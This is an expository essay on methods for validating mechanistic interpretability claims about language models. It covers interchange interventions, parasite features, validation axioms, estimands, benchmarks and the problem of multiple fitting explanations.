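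Suppose a model adds two-digit numbers by adding the ones digits, adding the tens digits, and carrying a one when necessary. For 27 + 64, the carry is 1 and the answer is 91. For 18 + 11, the carry is 0. If a researcher runs the algorithm on the first sum but gives it the carry from the second, it returns 81. The researcher then uses activation patching to make the matching swap in the network and checks whether the network also answers 81. This test, called an interchange intervention, is more demanding than ablation because the network must give a particular wrong answer, not just make a mistake.

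*Interpretability at Scale* (2023) defines the usual score as the proportion of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), researchers who study large networks aim for an approximate match in practice.

The network is unlikely to have a neuron dedicated to the carry, so researchers train a map that describes the activations in new coordinates, one of which is meant to represent the carry. The standard method, distributed alignment search, allows only rotations of the activation space. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that without this restriction, any network can be matched to any algorithm, given a few assumptions. The main ones are that the network solves the task, that every layer preserves all the information about the input, and that,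 for any given output, each layer has some state that produces it. A flexible enough map can then compute which input produced a state and select another state that leads to the required answer, so the map carries out the algorithm instead of the network.

Their experiments suggest that this is a practical danger. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". The proposed algorithm had a single internal variable, for the order in which the names appeared. With flexible maps, the algorithm perfectly matched untrained Pythia models, whose weights were still random. It also matched models that never learned the task.

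The best reply comes from one of Sutter and colleagues' own tests, in which the flexible map scored badly when the test sentences contained different names from the training sentences. A map that has found a real mechanism should keep working on new kinds of input, unlike one that has memorized how to get the right outputs. Sutter and colleagues agree that generalization should be central to such studies, although they have no formal rule for how much flexibility to allow.

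Simple maps can mislead too. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, tested a rule that no English speaker follows, on which masculine subjects take "is" and feminine subjects take "are". To see how a model could appear to follow it, imagine that two entries of its activation vector matter. The first is −3 for "man" and 3 for "woman". The second is −1 for singular subjects, and the model prefers "are" whenever it is positive. "The man next to the counter" gives (−3, −1), and "The woman next to the counter" gives (3, −1). Now swap the two sentences' values along the diagonal direction a = (1, 1)/√2, with the formula from the study of filler–gap constructions:

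b + (s · a − b · a) a = (−3, −1) + (3, 3) = (0, 2).

The second entry is now positive, so the model assigns "are" the higher probability. The model never uses the subject's gender to determine the verb, but the experiment makes it seem to, because the swap connected an entry that distinguishes the inputs to an unrelated one that changes the output.

Sutter and colleagues call such a connection a parasite feature. They found one for this rule in a Pythia model with a billion parameters, using a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. With the same kind of map, they also found a "carry" in Llama 3.1 8B, where rotations had failed. Two further tests counted against this result. When they removed the two directions involved, the model's accuracy on sums fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, though they acknowledge that other components may have compensated. They could also use the "carry" to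 change answers by amounts other than ten, which a real carry should not do.

For genuine number agreement, sentences with singular subjects already lay in the region of activation space where the model produces singular verbs, and those with plural subjects lay in the plural region. For the gender rule, all the sentences lay in the singular region until someone intervened. Researchers can therefore check any claimed variable fairly easily by seeing whether ordinary inputs already have the values that the claim assigns to them.

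### Checking every step

Interchange interventions compare only final outputs, so they can miss a mistake about what happens on the way. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, therefore propose axioms that also cover the intermediate steps. They treat the network and the researcher's description of it as two programs with the same number of steps. One function, α, translates activations into the terms of the description, such as "the carry is 1". Another, γ, translates back. For a chosen error rate ε, four conditions must hold on at least a share 1 − ε of inputs:

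1. If both programs run from the start to any given step, the description's result matches what α reads from the network.
2. Each step of the description, starting from what α reads just before it, gives what α reads just after it.
3. If the description replaces all the network's steps up to any given point, and γ translates its result back, the network's output stays the same.
4. If the description replaces any single step of the network, the output also stays the same.

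The second and fourth conditions test steps one at a time, and the others test them in sequence. Both kinds of test are necessary because small errors can add up: if each of ten steps is wrong for 1% of inputs, the whole sequence could be wrong for as many as 10%. Researchers can estimate the error rates by counting failures on test inputs. If there are no failures in 1,000 inputs, the standard method that Palumbo and colleagues use gives a 95% confidence interval for the error rate from zero to about 0.4%.

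They applied the axioms to the network that adds numbers by rotation, and found that the original evidence for that account included tests like the one-step tests but not the cumulative ones. They also trained a small transformer to decide whether a logical formula with ten clauses and up to five true-or-false variables can be true. Their analysis indicates that the transformer first divides the formula into clauses and then tries possible assignments of true and false, of which there are at most 32. They report evidence that the descriptions of both networks satisfy the four axioms.

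The gender rule would fail the axioms, because the ordinary model continues "The woman next to the counter" with "is". The false carry would be harder to catch. Llama gets the sums right and its activations do reveal whether there is a carry, so the description could satisfy at least the first two axioms. Palumbo and colleagues say that their axioms are necessary but may not be sufficient. The axioms also require a description of the whole computation, which is realistic for a small network but not when the goal is to label one neuron in a large model.

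### Naming the exact quantity

For a claim about a single component, a proposal from 2026 is easier to apply. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want every such claim to name its estimand, the exact quantity that would answer the question. For the plural neuron, one estimand is the average, over a stated set of sentences, of

log(odds of "these" against "this", neuron on) − log(odds of "these" against "this", neuron at zero).

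This specifies the words, the sentences and the intervention, which the label "plural neuron" does not. Setting the neuron to its average activation instead would change the estimand and perhaps the answer.

Joshi and colleagues also ask researchers to state which other hypotheses would give the same result. They compare such hypotheses to two iron filings, one of them magnetized, which look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet. Similarly, the word "these" cannot separate the number and frequency hypotheses, but "sundry" might.

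They sort claims using a ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest rung covers associations, such as whether the neuron's activation predicts plural nouns. The middle rung covers interventions, such as how the odds change on average when researchers switch the neuron off. The top rung covers counterfactuals about one case, such as whether BERT would have chosen "this" in a particular sentence if the neuron had been off. Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on a higher one. Counterfactuals are easier to test in networks than in people because a researcher can run the same sentence twice, but the researcher still has to decide which other activations to hold fixed.

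In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers with the evidence for them. Roughly half of the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. That figure depends on how strongly the team interpreted verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some researchers use loosely. But loose use can also make a label like "knowledge neuron" suggest more than an experiment has shown.

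### Test beds and repeated experiments

Researchers can also check their methods on networks whose workings they already know. For example, they can write a short program and compile it into transformer weights, so that they know what every component does. If a method attributes a different mechanism to the network, the method is wrong. However, compiled networks tend to be much tidier than trained ones, so a method that works on them may fail on a real language model.

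*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses language models instead. It covers four tasks and five models. One part tests how well methods find the components and connections that matter for a task, and the other tests whether methods can locate a variable, such as the carry in addition, in a model's activations. Distributed alignment search did best at locating variables, while features from sparse autoencoders did no better than plain neurons. This result weakens the case for using these features in place of neurons, which some researchers had thought were poor units of analysis.

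The variables in the second part are plausible guesses about how a model might solve a task, so the answers are not known in the way they are for a compiled program. For example, if Llama 3.1 adds without using a carry, a method that correctly reports finding no carry gets a low score.

This also makes progress on the benchmark hard to interpret. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a competition that used the benchmark. Combining several methods helped to find circuits, and non-linear methods were substantially better at locating variables. Models may well store some variables in a non-linear form, but non-linear maps can also match an algorithm to an untrained network. A higher score is better evidence if the same method scores badly on a network with random weights.

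A well-defined task makes an experiment easier for others to repeat, and AI agents have begun to repeat experiments in interpretability research. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built an agent that reads a study's report, runs its code, and tests whether its findings extend to new models or data. They tried it on 30 studies, 20 by AI agents and 10 by people. More than 90% had at least one problem with reproducibility, and 80% had at least one with coherence, such as a conclusion that went beyond the results. The agent caught 67 of the 87 failures that human experts identified and found 51 more they had missed.

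Many of these failures were missing packages or code that crashed, which doesn't make a finding false. The counting rule was also strict, since one failure in three runs of the agent was enough. Other problems were more serious. One study reported a correlation of 0.66 as a measure of how well a circuit matched the model, but the repeated experiment gave 0.72. The original had used only some of the examples, without explaining why. The new figure was better, but a reader of the report could not have known that the score depended on the choice of examples.

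### Judging findings by their use

Some researchers would rather ask whether a finding is useful than whether a description is correct. In 2025 Neel Nanda and others argued for a "pragmatic" approach, in which researchers choose measurable tasks that stand in for an important goal and judge their methods by success on those tasks. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) develops a similar standard. They call work actionable if it guides decisions outside interpretability research that people would not have made otherwise, and they rate it by how precisely it specifies the action and how well it tests the results.

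Unlike the others, this standard requires researchers to compare their method with ordinary alternatives, such as rewording the prompt or training the model further, and not just with other interpretability methods. Orgad and colleagues cite a benchmark on which these alternatives often did better at steering a model's behaviour.

A method can also meet this standard even if its theory is doubtful. Orgad and colleagues list model editing among the successes, describing it as a precise and well-tested action that grew out of the view of MLP layers as memories. Yet editing can work at layers that show little sign of storing the fact. If usefulness is the only standard, neither this discrepancy nor the name "knowledge neuron" matters.

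Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, studied an AI agent that browses websites and sometimes tries to click on things that aren't there. They found a direction in its activations that predicted these errors before the agent wrote anything. Steering along this direction corrected 85% of the errors and spoiled 7% of the valid actions. Since about a third of all actions were errors, that is roughly 277 repaired and 47 spoiled in every 1,000. But a small change in how the prompt listed the available actions removed much of the benefit, and nobody could have told in advance when the steering would stop working.

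Joshi and colleagues' main objection to a purely pragmatic approach is that success on a stand-in task is informative only if it rules out internal explanations that would also succeed there but fail at the real goal. Orgad and colleagues largely agree, since their own criteria include testing explanations by intervention on "tasks with well-defined semantics". They also accept David Bau's point, made in defense of curiosity-driven research, that nobody can predict which findings will prove useful. For example, Geva and colleagues recommended no particular action in their study of MLP layers, but it helped inspire model editing. Usefulness is therefore a good reason to value a finding, but it cannot show that a label is accurate.

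### When many mechanisms fit

A more basic objection is that even a perfectly defined task may not have a single right explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to list every possible circuit in it, and they found 85 that computed the function perfectly. On average, the neurons in each of these circuits could be interpreted in about 536 consistent ways. They also searched the network for matches to two candidate algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each algorithm.

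The problem got worse with more neurons, as the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 with two neurons in each hidden layer to 910,000 with five. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match with an algorithm, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

This is partly because the task is so easy. Apart from some random noise, "exclusive or" has only four possible inputs, and many different explanations can give the right output for all of them. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logical functions at once, the number of explanations fell, although it stopped falling significantly after about four functions. Adding inputs and contrasts to a task should help in the same way, but may still leave more than one explanation.

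It may not matter if several explanations remain. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. A researcher who only wants to predict or control a network could likewise accept several explanations, but can't call one of them "the" mechanism. This affects cognitive labels more than it affects modest claims. "Switching off this neuron lowers the odds of 'these'" stays true however many explanations fit, but "this is where BERT keeps its knowledge of the plural" implies that the other explanations are wrong.

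### Narrow tasks and their names

Easily defined tasks may also be too narrow to be interesting. Aghzal and colleagues observe that most of the field's successes come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs. A minimal pair such as "The keys to the cabinet are" and "The key to the cabinet is" is easy to write. For the browsing agent, they tried to build pairs by deleting the valid action it had chosen from its list of options. The agent then made an error in only 38% of cases, and the two runs soon diverged too far to compare usefully. The best adjustment to particular layers and attention heads fixed only 8.9% of the errors.

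So the method can't yet be applied to some of the behaviour that people most want to understand. Calling a component an "error neuron" or a "planning circuit" doesn't change that, because researchers who can't construct the contrasts don't have the evidence for the label.

The name of a task, like the name of a benchmark, can also reintroduce a cognitive label. McDermott's renaming test applies to tasks as well as components. A researcher who has to write "task 14" instead of "determiner–noun agreement" must explain that the task is to choose between "this" or "that" and "these" or "those" in each sentence, and the claim about the neuron then covers only that choice.

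A broader name for a component is still justified if the component contributes in the same way to several tasks that share little except the ability in question. For grammatical number, these tasks could include choosing determiners, verbs and pronouns to agree with both familiar and invented nouns. BERT's plural neuron has not met this standard, because the searches with verbs and reflexive pronouns did not find it.
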